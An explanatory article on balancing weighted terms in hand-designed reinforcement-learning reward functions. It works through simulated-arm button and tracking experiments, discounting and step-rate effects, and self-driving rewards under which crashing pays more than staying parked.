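# Balancing competing terms in hand-designed reward functions for reinforcement learning

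## What a reward function with several terms is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. A rule called the reward function computes this number, and training pushes the program towards behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. Designers often write the reward function by hand, and often as a sum of several parts. For example, it might add a bonus for finishing the task and subtract penalties for being far from the goal and for using energy. Each part is a term, and the number that multiplies it is its weight. Changing the weights can change which behaviour collects the most reward, so the designer has to decide how much each term should count relative to the others.

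### A simulated arm and a button

In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated human arm to press buttons. The arm has 26 muscles and moves at the shoulder, elbow and wrist. It faces four coloured buttons and a display that shows one of their colours. It has four seconds to press the matching button hard enough.

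The *agent* is the program that controls the muscles. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the arm is, how it is moving and which colour the display shows. The agent gets information about the state through simulated vision, touch and a sense of the arm's posture. An *action* is one set of signals to the muscles, and the *policy* is the agent's learned rule for choosing an action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run, which here starts with the arm hanging down and lasts for ten button trials.

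The agent receives a reward at every step, but training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards in order, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 8 that lies fifty steps ahead adds about 4.8 to the return. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Training is a search for that policy, and the search can fail.

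Selder and colleagues wrote the arm's reward at each step as

r = w_bonus·f_bonus − w_distance·f_distance − w_effort·f_effort

The three weights are zero or positive, so the minus signs turn distance and effort into costs.

The task bonus, f_bonus, equals 1 at the moment the arm presses the correct button and 0 at every other moment, so it carries no information about how to achieve a press.

The distance term, f_distance, grows with the gap between the fingertip and the button, so the agent loses less at each step when the finger is closer. Selder and colleagues tried the plain distance, its square, and a curve, (1 − e^(−10·distance))/10, that levels off at 0.1 as the distance grows. None of these gives the agent a reason to push once the finger touches the button.

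The effort term, f_effort, measures how hard the body works. An arm can reach a button through infinitely many combinations of joint movement and muscle activity, and this term gives the economical or smooth ones a higher reward. The simplest version adds up the squared muscle signals. Another combines muscle signals, mechanical work and jerk (the rate at which the joints' acceleration changes), each with its own coefficient, so a single term can itself be a weighted sum. An agent with only an effort term would do best by not moving, so the researchers left that case out of their experiments.

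### Task metric and training reward

Selder and colleagues judged the trained policies by the share of trials in which the arm pressed the right button in time and by the average time per trial, counting a failed trial as four seconds. These are *task metrics*, the measures the designer cares about. The training reward is different, and time does not appear in its equation. Speed affects the return only because distance and effort penalties add up during a trial and because discounting shrinks a late bonus. A policy can press fewer buttons than another and still get a higher return if it saves enough effort.

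Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, point out that a reward function that matches the task metric exactly is often *sparse*, giving 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Designers rarely use such rewards, because agents can have difficulty learning from them. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explains that an agent that has received no reward has nothing from which to update its policy, so it acts more or less at random until it happens to succeed. When success comes at the end of a long sequence of actions, the single reward gives little indication of which actions earned it.

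Some reinforcement learning methods run a group of attempts at the same task and learn from the differences between their scores, so a group with identical scores gives no learning signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. *Tev* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents for long tasks, gives a figure of 44% for a success rate of 5% and groups of sixteen. In one of its experiments with a reward only at the end, all 192 attempts scored 0, so none of the 24 groups gave any signal.

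Sparse reward does not always fail, though. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports successful training from camera images on several real robots with a reward of −1 at every step until the robot reached the goal. (This reward is the same whatever the agent does before reaching the goal, so it gives no more guidance than a bonus at the end.) The resulting policies could even beat those trained with guiding rewards on metrics designed for the guiding rewards. Training succeeded only when the untrained policy reached the goal often enough by chance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where an agent must rotate a crystal to a target orientation, a reward of −1 per step and +100 at the target slowed training compared with a denser reward but led to the same final performance.

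The 26-muscle arm seems not to meet that condition. Agents that Selder and colleagues trained on the bonus alone learned to press one of the four buttons most of the time, but their movements towards the other three were uncoordinated.

Designers therefore add *dense* terms, which give the agent information at nearly every step. The arm's mixture of terms is common. According to *RDA* (2026), the official dense rewards of ManiSkill, a set of simulated robot tasks, typically combine distance terms with success bonuses, and those of HumanoidBench, a similar set for humanoid robots, include terms for object tracking, balance and closeness to the goal.

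Dense terms help, but someone has to set a weight for each one, and the task metric does not determine what that weight should be. A success rate, for example, does not show how many centimetres should count as much as one press. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) adds that each guiding component gives the policy something new to exploit.

### Terms that measure an outcome and terms that guide

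The bonus in the arm's reward measures something the designer wants, a correct press. The designer includes the distance term only to steer learning, since having a finger near the button has no value in itself. Researchers call this *reward shaping*.

The effort term is harder to classify because its role depends on what the designer wants. If the simulated arm should move like a person's, economical movement is part of the goal. The term is at most a way to reduce erratic movement if the designer only needs the button pressed. A term's role also depends on the task. Selder and colleagues also trained the arm to keep its fingertip on a moving sphere, and in that task closeness to the target is itself the goal.

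The right weight for an outcome term depends on the designer's preferences, such as how much extra effort one more successful press is worth, and training runs cannot determine it. The right weight for a guiding term is instead whichever one produces the policy that scores best on the task metric. The designer has to find it by experiment, and it may depend on how the agent learns.

A weighted sum combines both kinds of term into one number, and the agent maximizes that number without distinguishing the terms that define the task from those meant only to guide learning. Booth and colleagues describe reward shaping as overloading the reward function, since it has to convey the task metric and guide learning at once, and they warn that improvised shaping is likely to change the best policy. Some forms of guidance provably leave the best policy unchanged, but a plain penalty on distance doesn't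 have that guarantee.

### Only the ratios of the weights matter, in theory

In their baseline for the button task, Selder and colleagues set the weights for bonus, distance and effort to 8, 1 and 1. Suppose a designer multiplies all three by ten. Every reward becomes ten times as large, and so does every return:

10r₁ + γ·10r₂ + γ²·10r₃ + … = 10G

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant doesn't change how the policies rank by return, so the best policy stays the same. Weights of 80, 10 and 10 therefore define the same problem as 8, 1 and 1, while 8, 1 and 2 define a different one. Three weights give the designer only two free choices, such as the ratios of bonus to distance and effort to distance.

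Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved a result that supports the same conclusion but starts from a person's preferences. They considered preferences between possible histories of observations and actions, including gambles over such histories, and asked when a sum of rewards can represent them. If the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth about delay, a suitable reward function exists, and it is unique up to a positive scale factor, which sets the unit of reward.

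The equivalence concerns the best policy, which a training run may never reach. Booth and colleagues speculate that large rewards combined with a high learning rate (the size of the adjustment an algorithm makes after each experience) could keep training from settling within a fixed budget, whereas smaller rewards in the same ratios would not.

### Adding a constant can change the task

Multiplying the reward by a constant is harmless to the best policy. Adding a constant at every step may not be. Take a simpler task with one button, where a press ends the episode and a time limit ends it after 80 steps. Leave out discounting, and compare an agent that presses at step 10 with one that never presses:

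- Reward of −1 per step: pressing returns −10, never pressing returns −80.
- Reward of +1 per step: pressing returns +10, never pressing returns +80.

The second line differs from the first only by a constant 2 per step, but the best policy changes from pressing the button quickly to avoiding it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the same reversal in a small grid world where the agent receives −1 for each step on the way to a goal. A bonus for pressing the button makes the best policy less sensitive to an added constant, but a large enough constant still reverses it. With a bonus of 8 and a penalty of 1 per step, pressing at step 10 returns −2 and never pressing returns −80, so pressing remains better until the added constant exceeds 78/70, or about 1.11 per step.

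The effect occurs only when episodes vary in length. If every episode lasts T steps, the constant c adds cT to every undiscounted return and the ranking does not change. This is true of the arm's sphere-following task, which always runs for ten seconds. The constant can change the ranking in the button task, because a correct press ends the trial early.

A designer can write a distance term as a penalty, −distance, or as a reward for closeness, such as 1 − distance. Both favour being nearer, and they differ by exactly 1 per step, but they affect the agent's incentive to finish differently. Suppose the agent's finger rests beside a button, and pressing it ends the episode. Under the penalty, the agent still has a reason to press. Under the reward for closeness, it collects reward by hovering there, and pressing the button would end that reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly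 warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed end.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* also describes a task whose reward values avoid this problem. A delivery van loses at least 1 point for each move, gains 50 at its destination, and can pick up a coin worth 1 on some squares. The coins never run out, but each one at best cancels the penalty for a move, so the van cannot gain reward by circling. If each coin were worth 2, the van could gain 1 point on every visit to a coin square with the lower-penalty road surface. With no time limit and no discounting, collecting coins might then yield more reward than any delivery.

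The designer therefore has to choose the sign and zero point of each term as well as the ratios of the weights, and searching for good ratios takes a lot of computing time. Three terms have two ratios, and trying five values for each makes 25 combinations. Selder and colleagues report that training one policy for a muscle model of this kind takes 12 to 72 hours on a modern workstation, so training once with each combination would take 300 to 1,800 hours. Ten terms have nine ratios, which with five values each would make nearly two million combinations. In practice, most designers adjust the numbers by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92% said they had done this for their latest reward function. How should a designer set the ratios, and does any rule set them well across tasks?

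## What a weight does: exchange rates that add up over time

A weight sets an exchange rate between outcomes. In the button task of Selder and colleagues, although the bonus has a weight of 8 and distance only 1, the agent receives the bonus once per press and incurs the distance penalty at every step. If the distance term is the plain distance in metres, a fingertip half a metre from the button incurs a penalty of 0.5 per step, so 16 steps at that distance, or 0.8 seconds at 20 steps a second, cancel the bonus for one press.

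To compare two terms, a designer has to multiply each weight by the usual size of its term and by the number of steps on which the term applies. The number of steps depends on what the agent does. A faster movement incurs the penalties charged at each step fewer times but takes more effort, and the best policy balances the two. In a simple enough task, this balance can be solved for exactly.

### A point mass that chooses its own speed

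Suppose an agent moves an object with a mass of 1 along a frictionless line by choosing the force on it at each moment. The object has to travel a distance D in a time T, starting and ending at rest. Effort is the squared force added up over the movement. The least effort comes from starting with a forward force of 6D/T² and reducing it at a constant rate to −6D/T², so the object speeds up for the first half of the time and slows down for the second. The squared force then averages a third of its peak value, or 12D²/T⁴. Over T seconds, this adds up to an effort of 12D²/T³, so moving the object the same distance in half the time takes eight times the effort.

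Now let each second cost c and each unit of effort cost w. The total cost is

cT + 12wD²/T³

A longer movement costs more time and less effort. At the best duration, a slight delay costs exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative, c − 36wD²/T⁴, to zero gives

T* = (36wD²/c)^(1/4)

Only the ratio of w to c affects this duration. The effort part of the cost then equals cT*/3, so the total is (4/3)cT*.

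With c = 1 and w = 0.01, the best duration for a target at D = 0.3 is about 0.42, and the cost is about 0.57. For a target at D = 0.6, the best duration is 0.6 and the cost is 0.8. If the agent also receives a bonus of 0.6 for arriving and can stay where it is at no cost, moving to the near target returns about +0.03 and moving to the far one returns −0.2. The best policy therefore moves to the near target but stays put if offered only the far one, even though the weights are the same. Moving is worthwhile only for targets closer than about 0.34.

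The effort weight affects speed only weakly, because the best duration grows with the fourth root of the weight, so doubling the duration takes sixteen times the weight. But a small increase in the weight can stop the agent from moving at all. For the near target, raising w from 0.01 to 0.0126 lengthens the best movement from 0.42 to about 0.45. At 0.0127, the cost exceeds the bonus and the best policy is to stay still. Simulated arms with muscles can also stop moving when the effort weight is high. A designer who raises the weight in small steps and watches only the speed would get little warning before the agent stops.

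This result depends on the agent being able to stay still without penalty. If the time penalty instead accumulates until a 4-second limit, staying still incurs a penalty of 4, and moving to even the far target gives a much higher return. The return for doing nothing therefore matters as much as the size of the bonus.

*Vigour of self-paced reaching movement* similarly treats the duration of a human reach as a compromise between effort and a cost of time. In *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, a model that adds an energy cost to a constant times the duration predicts longer durations for longer distances, as the point-mass model does. A heavier point mass should also move more slowly, with T* growing as the square root of the mass. In *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed*, people moved more slowly with extra mass at the hand, but they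 were slower overall than a model that minimized energy alone predicted. Adding a cost for inaccuracy improved the fit. If a designer tried to match such movements with effort and time alone, the weights would have to make up for the missing accuracy term.

### The number of steps per second

The point-mass model penalizes time by the second. Reinforcement learning programs usually penalize it by the step, and a designer can change the number of steps per second without changing any weight.

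Suppose pressing a button takes one second and earns a bonus of 8, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. At 20 steps a second, the penalties add up to 2 and the net reward is +6. At 100 steps a second, they add up to 10 and the net reward is −2. An agent that can decline without penalty should press the button in the first case but not in the second.

The designer can avoid this by setting recurring penalties per second and multiplying them by the length of a step. A penalty of 2 per second becomes 0.1 per step at 20 steps a second and 0.02 at 100. The bonus needs no correction, since the agent receives it once at either rate. Multiplying the whole reward by the step length, including the bonus, would not fix the problem because the ratio between the terms would stay the same.

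The discount factor needs converting too. A factor of 0.99 per step reduces a reward one second away to 82% of its value at 20 steps a second, but to 37% at 100. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) raises γ to the power of the step length and multiplies rewards by the step length. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) converts a factor of 0.25 per second to about 0.95 for a step of 40 milliseconds.

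These conversions keep the task the same, but they do not guarantee that an agent will learn it equally well. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) reports results from multiplying rewards by the step length in control tasks and a trading task where steps varied in length. Most results were worse than those without the scaling or statistically indistinguishable from them. The paper's explanation is that such scaling can distort the learning signal and make it noisier.

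### Discounting

Even at a fixed step length, discounting changes the exchange rate between a bonus at the end and penalties along the way. Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 0.05 on each of 100 steps and then a bonus of 8. Without discounting, the return is 8 − 5 = +3. With γ = 0.99, the bonus shrinks to about 2.93, while the penalties shrink less, to about 3.17, because most of them come earlier. The return is now about −0.24, so an agent that can decline the attempt for a return of 0 should do so.

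The bonus justifies an attempt of up to 160 steps without discounting, but only up to 95 with γ = 0.99. A designer who changes γ to make learning more stable also changes which goals are worth pursuing.

The effect comes from discounting each reward by its own delay. A model of reaching in *Kinematic signatures in reaching movements during spaceflight* instead subtracts effort from reward and divides the whole difference by a number that grows with the movement's duration. This makes long movements less attractive, but it cannot turn a positive result into a negative one.

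### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The same arithmetic applies to published reward functions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, published between 2017 and 2020, and examined ten of them closely. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes, and assumed that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car.

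Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to estimate both returns. (In the tenth, a collision appeared impossible.) Under seven of the nine reward functions, the crash had the higher return.

The driving system CIRL ran at ten steps a second. Its reward at each step was the car's speed in km/h, and it subtracted 100 for hitting a vehicle. At 60 km/h, two steps of driving more than offset the collision. Driving half of a one-kilometre route at that speed adds up to 18,000. Knox and colleagues subtracted the 100 for a collision and another 1,000 for a second spent in the oncoming lane, which left 16,900, compared with 0 for a parked car.

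In another function, most of the difference came from the penalty for waiting. A car that stayed parked until the time limit lost about 6,000 for failing to match the desired speed, while the penalty for a collision was 50. The table gives estimated returns for six of the nine functions, using the assumptions of Knox and colleagues.

| Task | Penalty for the crash itself | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Completed trip |
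|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL, town driving | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with rewards for matching a set speed and path | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving among pedestrians | about 2,330 | about −2,340 | −120 | −31.4 |

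These estimates rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, but the margins are wide. In the roundabout task, a car that crashed at once would receive a return of about −11, better than the −50 for waiting out the time limit. For a highway task, the original paper's first author did not know how long a step lasted in simulated time, so Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps a second. At that rate, the reward for a third of a second at top speed offsets the penalty for a collision. One of the seven functions came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues note that real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

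One could also object that Knox and colleagues left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used. They regarded it as an aid to learning, not part of the task. Discounting would not reverse the result for CIRL. With CIRL's discount factor of 0.9 per step, a crash 300 steps away has almost no effect on the return at the start of the drive, while the speed reward still adds up to about 600.

### Indifference points

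Two functions passed the first test, the ones for crossing an intersection and for LeTS-Drive. Knox and colleagues then asked how safe a driver has to be before driving has a higher expected return than staying parked. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, and assume that every failed trip ends in a crash halfway. The two choices are equally good when

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

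where G is the return. Solving for p gives the *indifference point*:

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

At this point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crashed trip itself adds half a route. The distance driven per crash is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

At the intersection, the reward was −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing took about 4 seconds and returned 0.8, a crash returned about −10.1 including the time before it, and waiting out the 20-second limit returned −1. Driving and waiting therefore have equal expected returns when the probability of crossing safely is p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83, which is roughly five successful crossings per crash. On a route of about 20 metres, driving has the higher expected return if the car covers more than about 110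 metres per crash.

The time limit also affects this figure, although it is not a weight. The same paper used a limit of 60 seconds for intersections with a blocked view. With everything else unchanged, waiting then returns −3, and the required distance falls to about 47 metres per crash. Because the car loses more by waiting, it can crash more often before waiting becomes the better choice.

LeTS-Drive had a much heavier penalty, 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. Its indifference point was about 0.96, or 25 successful trips per crash. Each trip was 40 metres long, so this comes to about 1 km per crash. This was the strictest of the nine functions, but Knox and colleagues estimate that a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would still earn more reward by driving than by not driving.

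The human figure is rough. Knox and colleagues took police-reported collisions per kilometre for that age group and multiplied the risk by 37 to allow for alcohol. A kilometre among simulated pedestrians also differs from a kilometre of ordinary road. Neither problem seems likely to account for a factor of 2,000.

To match the drunk teenager's 2,000 km per crash by changing only the collision penalty, the designers of the intersection task would have needed a penalty of about 180,000, against a bonus of 1.

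An indifference point is the highest crash rate at which setting out is still worthwhile for a driver under the reward function. It does not predict how often a trained car will crash. Under all nine functions, a completed trip returned more than a crash, so an agent that can avoid crashing has a reason to do so.

### Penalties that keep the car parked

Collision penalties that large can prevent the agent from learning to drive. The agent drives badly at the start of training, so it may learn, correctly, that driving at its current skill earns less reward than staying parked. It then stops driving and never gets the practice it needs.

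In the intersection task, for example, an agent that succeeds on one crossing in ten and crashes on the rest has an expected return of about −9, against −1 for waiting. Driving has a higher expected return than waiting only once the agent succeeds on 83% of its attempts. With a collision penalty of 1 instead of 10, that threshold falls to about 5%.

Knox and colleagues agree that an agent can get stuck in this way, but not that the penalty should stay light permanently. The penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the agent currently drives, so it should rise as the agent improves. They suggest fixing the true penalty at a level acceptable on real roads and treating any lower value as temporary reward shaping. The penalty would start small and rise gradually to its true value during training. Once the shaping ends, the best policy is the one that is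 best under the true reward. Starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well could also help.

This answers the objection in principle, but it does not show that an agent would keep driving, and learn to drive well, as the penalty approached 180,000. Knox and colleagues left it to later work to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass their tests.

Some designers now change weights during training in a similar way. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026), the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road grow while a reward for progress fades to zero. The progress reward helps agents discover how to reach a goal early in training, and the safety penalties dominate later. *CORAL* (2026) also schedules its weights over several stages, with a bonus for finishing a route that grows from stage to stage. A rising penalty is consistent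 with the proposal of Knox and colleagues only if its final value reflects an acceptable level of risk.

Other designers keep the penalties small. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that if the penalty for leaving the lane is too large, the car tends to wait for the episode to run out. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, chose a collision penalty small enough that an untrained agent would not earn less reward by starting to drive.

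A car can also stay still for reasons unrelated to crash penalties. Jaeger and colleagues trained agents on the reward of an earlier driving system, Roach, which adds separate terms for speed, position and orientation. In one set of runs, the agent got stuck standing still on many routes, because a stationary car still did well on position and orientation. In other runs, it learned early in training to wait at green lights. Standing still at a red light earned the full speed reward at every step, and red lights lasted much longer than green ones, so waiting for the next red light was an easy way to collect reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator* (2025) lists a small bonus for every step without a collision, which has a similar weakness because a parked car collects it too.

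### Driving rewards since the survey

The papers that Knox and colleagues examined are now at least six years old, but Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner found many of the same weaknesses in a later review, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Most of the driving rewards they reviewed added the terms together. The only general method they found for checking such rewards was Knox and colleagues' manual one, which they considered hard to apply in a domain as complex as driving.

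*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a way to automate part of the work before training begins. It represents the reward function as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and software searches for sequences of events that violate a stated condition. One condition is that no reward may increase after an unsafe situation occurs, so that accumulated reward cannot outweigh the penalty. This limits only the reward a car gains after the unsafe event, so reward gained before it, which caused the trouble in CIRL, seems to need its own limit.

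Several later papers give enough detail to repeat the comparison between a crash and a parked car, leaving out discounting and minor terms. The results are mixed:

- The 2022 reward in *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* pays the car's speed in metres per second at each step, up to a desired 8, and charges 200 for a collision. About 25 steps at full speed cancel the crash, so any longer drive that ends in one returns more than staying parked.
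- In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), reaching the goal earns 1 and each collision costs 0.75. A crash halfway with no arrival returns −0.75, which is worse than the 0 for staying put. But the episode continues after a collision, so a car that crashes once and still arrives returns +0.25.
- Jaeger and colleagues pay up to 100 points for completing the route. A collision ends the episode and costs 1 more point. A crash halfway returns 49, against 0 for a parked car.
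- Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, pay 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints. At the highest collision weight they used, a crash at 10 metres per second costs 2. A crash halfway then returns −1, so staying parked is better. Driving still pays for a car that crashes twice for every successful trip.

A reward function can be less cautious than its one-off terms make it look, because rewards for progress add up. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) sets a penalty of 500 for a collision and a reward of 200 for reaching the goal. It also gives 50 for each unit of progress along the route, so ten units of progress cancel one collision.

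Jaeger and colleagues' result follows partly from the task metric. They designed their reward to match the driving score of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. This score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each violation, so a car that crashes halfway still outscores a parked car, which gets zero. Benchmarks also set different exchange rates. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* that CARLA's scoring penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan, another driving benchmark, doesn't penalize running a red light at all.

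A lenient exchange rate does not necessarily produce a dangerous driver. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew the reward weights at random for each simulated car and gave them to the policy as an input, so that a single policy learned many driving styles. Sisask and colleagues modelled their own reward on this one and wanted some reckless drivers in the traffic. Half of their cars had a collision weight so low that crashing halfway at 10 metres per second would return more than staying parked. Yet the policy of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, probably because careful driving usually slows progress only a little, so even a small penalty favours it.

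The exchange rate matters more when safety and progress conflict. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car blocked by an obstacle. If every step of waiting adds a penalty, the total can eventually exceed the penalty for driving into the obstacle. In the roundabout task from the earlier survey, the penalty was 1 for each second of waiting and 10 for a collision, so a car that expected to wait much longer than ten seconds would lose less by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues' reward has no penalty for waiting. A car blocked halfway along its route keeps its 50 points if it waits and drops to 49 if it crashes, so waiting is better however long the obstacle stays.

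## How each term changes behaviour: experiments with simulated arms

A designer can work out which behaviour a reward function favours, but training may not produce it. Selder and colleagues therefore trained their simulated arm with one, two or all three of the bonus, distance and effort terms, and then varied the weights one at a time. They released 517 policies, most of them for button-pressing, pointing and tracking tasks. In an earlier study, *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers trained 60 policies on the button task alone. Its appendix lists settings that help in interpreting the later results.

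### Three tasks for the same arm

Besides the button task, the researchers used two tasks with a sphere. In the pointing task, a sphere appears in front of the arm, and the agent has to hold its fingertip inside the sphere for half a second. The sphere's position and size vary, and a new one appears after each success or after four seconds. In the tracking task, the sphere moves and the agent has to keep its fingertip inside.

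The agent receives the bonus once per successful trial in the button-pressing and pointing tasks. In the tracking task, it receives the bonus at every step when the fingertip is inside the sphere.

Training lasted 35 million steps for the button task and 50 million for each of the others. The researchers then ran every policy for five episodes with the same targets. This gave 50 trials per policy for buttons and pointing, so each trial accounts for two percentage points of a policy's success rate. For tracking, they measured the average distance from the fingertip to the sphere's surface and the share of time the fingertip was inside the sphere. They also watched videos of the movements.

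Training starts from random values in the agent's neural network, so the same reward function can produce different policies. Selder and colleagues began with seven training runs for each reward function in the button task. The early results varied little in most settings, so they cut this to three runs for rewards without a bonus and one for rewards without a distance term. For the pointing and tracking tasks, they used three runs for each reward function, or one if it had no distance term.

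### What the distance and effort terms penalize

The three distance functions differ in where they give the agent an incentive to move. The table shows the penalty per step with a weight of 1.

| Distance function | Penalty at 50 cm | Saved by moving from 50 to 40 cm | Saved by moving from 5 cm to contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Squared distance | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
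| Exponential, (1 − e^(−10·distance))/10 | 0.099 | 0.0012 | 0.039 |

The squared distance gives an agent very little extra reward for covering the last few centimetres, while the exponential function gives it very little for setting out from far away. These differences should matter most when each movement is penalised for effort.

Selder and colleagues compared four effort models. In the formulas, u stands for the muscle signals, τ for the torques (turning forces) that the muscles produce at the joints, and q for the joint angles. One dot marks a rate of change, two dots mark an acceleration, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared components.

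| Effort model | Formula | What it penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle model (DC) | c₁‖u‖² | Strong muscle signals |
| Torque-change model (CTC) | c₁‖u‖² + c₂‖τ̇‖² | Strong muscle signals and rapid changes in torque |
| Acceleration model (JAC) | c₁‖u‖² + c₂‖q̈‖² | Strong muscle signals and fast changes in joint speed |
| Jerk model (EJK) | (c₁·energy + c₂·jerk + c₃·work)/(c₁ + c₂ + c₃) | Average muscle signal, changes in joint acceleration, and mechanical work at the shoulder and elbow |

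In the preliminary study, the three coefficients of the jerk model were 1, 8 and 1, so jerk had 80% of the weight within that term.

### Leaving terms out

With the bonus alone, the arm learned to press only one of the four buttons, and its success rate stayed below 25%. A bonus weight of 50 did no better than one of 8, as expected with no other term to weigh it against. In the pointing task, agents trained on the bonus alone reached only the spheres close to the arm's starting position, which are the ones random movement is most likely to hit.

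With the distance term alone, the agent learned which button to approach but touched it from the side without pressing it. The distance falls to zero, or nearly so, wherever the finger meets the button's surface, so pressing gains nothing. A press also starts the next trial, with a new distance to cover. Waiting delays the penalties for that reach until the four seconds run out, and discounting makes later penalties count for less. A finger resting against the side of the button therefore does about as well as the distance term allows. In the preliminary study, Selder and colleagues argue that this behaviour lowers the return because the episode does not end early. That would be true only if some distance remained while the finger rested there.

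In the pointing task, agents trained on distance alone hovered near the edge of the sphere and trembled, so they seldom stayed inside for the full half-second. The reward has no term for staying still. With the plain distance, a slip of one centimetre lowers the reward by only 0.01 per step, even though it can take the agent out of the sphere.

Combining the bonus and distance terms fixed most of these problems. The arm pressed nearly every button, and in the pointing task it held its finger inside the sphere in at least 90% of trials, with less trembling. However, with the squared or exponential distance, the arm pressed the red button with the base of the index finger, often after several attempts, while with the plain distance it used the fingertip. The slopes in the table do not explain this difference, since the exponential function still rewards the last few centimetres.

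When the reward had distance and effort terms but no bonus, the arm again touched buttons from the side or stopped before reaching them. In the pointing task, the squared distance term made agents stop short of the sphere with every effort model, as expected if closing the last five centimetres reduces the penalty by only 0.0025 per step. The exponential distance term had the same effect with the acceleration and torque-change models.

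Heavier effort weights made the arm fail differently with each model. The preliminary study raised the weight to 10 times its usual value for the acceleration model and 100 times for the muscle and torque-change models, again without a bonus. With the acceleration model, the arm rose but stayed straight, probably because bending the elbow means accelerating a joint. With the muscle model, the arm bent and lifted but stopped below the buttons. Holding an arm up takes muscle signals at every step, so a lower position incurs a smaller effort penalty. With the torque-change model, the arm did not move.

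In the button task with the jerk model, the arm also stayed still when the reward had effort and bonus terms but no distance term, whether the bonus weight was 1, 8 or 50. The agent stops moving because its early attempts bring more penalty than reward. It then never discovers the bonus, so increasing the bonus makes no difference.

With all three terms, the result depended on the distance function. The plain distance gave success rates of at least 96% in the button task with every effort model. The exponential distance did worse with the torque-change and acceleration models. In the preliminary study, an arm trained with the torque-change model and either the squared or exponential distance could not press the upper two buttons and rested at the lower ones. Selder and colleagues suspect that the plain distance gave just enough incentive to start moving towards the next button, because its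 penalty is larger at the start of a movement. The table supports this explanation for the exponential distance, where moving the first ten centimetres barely reduces the penalty, but not for the squared distance. At half a metre, the squared distance is nearly as steep as the plain one, though the difference grows when the buttons are closer together.

Agents trained without an effort term were not consistently faster than those trained with one, even though the effort term slows the arm in the point-mass model. This may be because the term also removes clumsy movements that waste time, such as repeated attempts with the back of the hand.

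### Why tracking is different

In the tracking task, the agent followed the sphere accurately with the bonus alone. It receives the bonus at every step inside the sphere, so it learns within a fraction of a second whether a small movement helped. The bonus therefore guides movement much as a distance term does. Adding an effort term to the bonus still worked with the muscle, torque-change and jerk models, but with the acceleration model the arm did not move.

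The distance term alone kept the finger near the sphere but left it trembling. Adding the bonus to the distance term did not reliably help. Agents trained with distance and effort mostly stayed closer to the sphere than those that also received a bonus. Agents trained with all three terms tended to hold the finger to the left of the sphere if the distance was plain and to the right if it was squared.

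The size of the bonus may account for some of this. At 20 steps a second, ten seconds inside the sphere is 200 steps, so a bonus weight of 8 yields up to 1,600 per episode, while ten button presses at the same weight yield 80. The exponential distance penalty totals at most 20 over ten seconds of tracking. The numbering of the runs suggests that the comparison with and without a bonus used a weight of 8. When Selder and colleagues later tried weights of 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 8, the largest gave worse tracking than the smaller ones, including 0.

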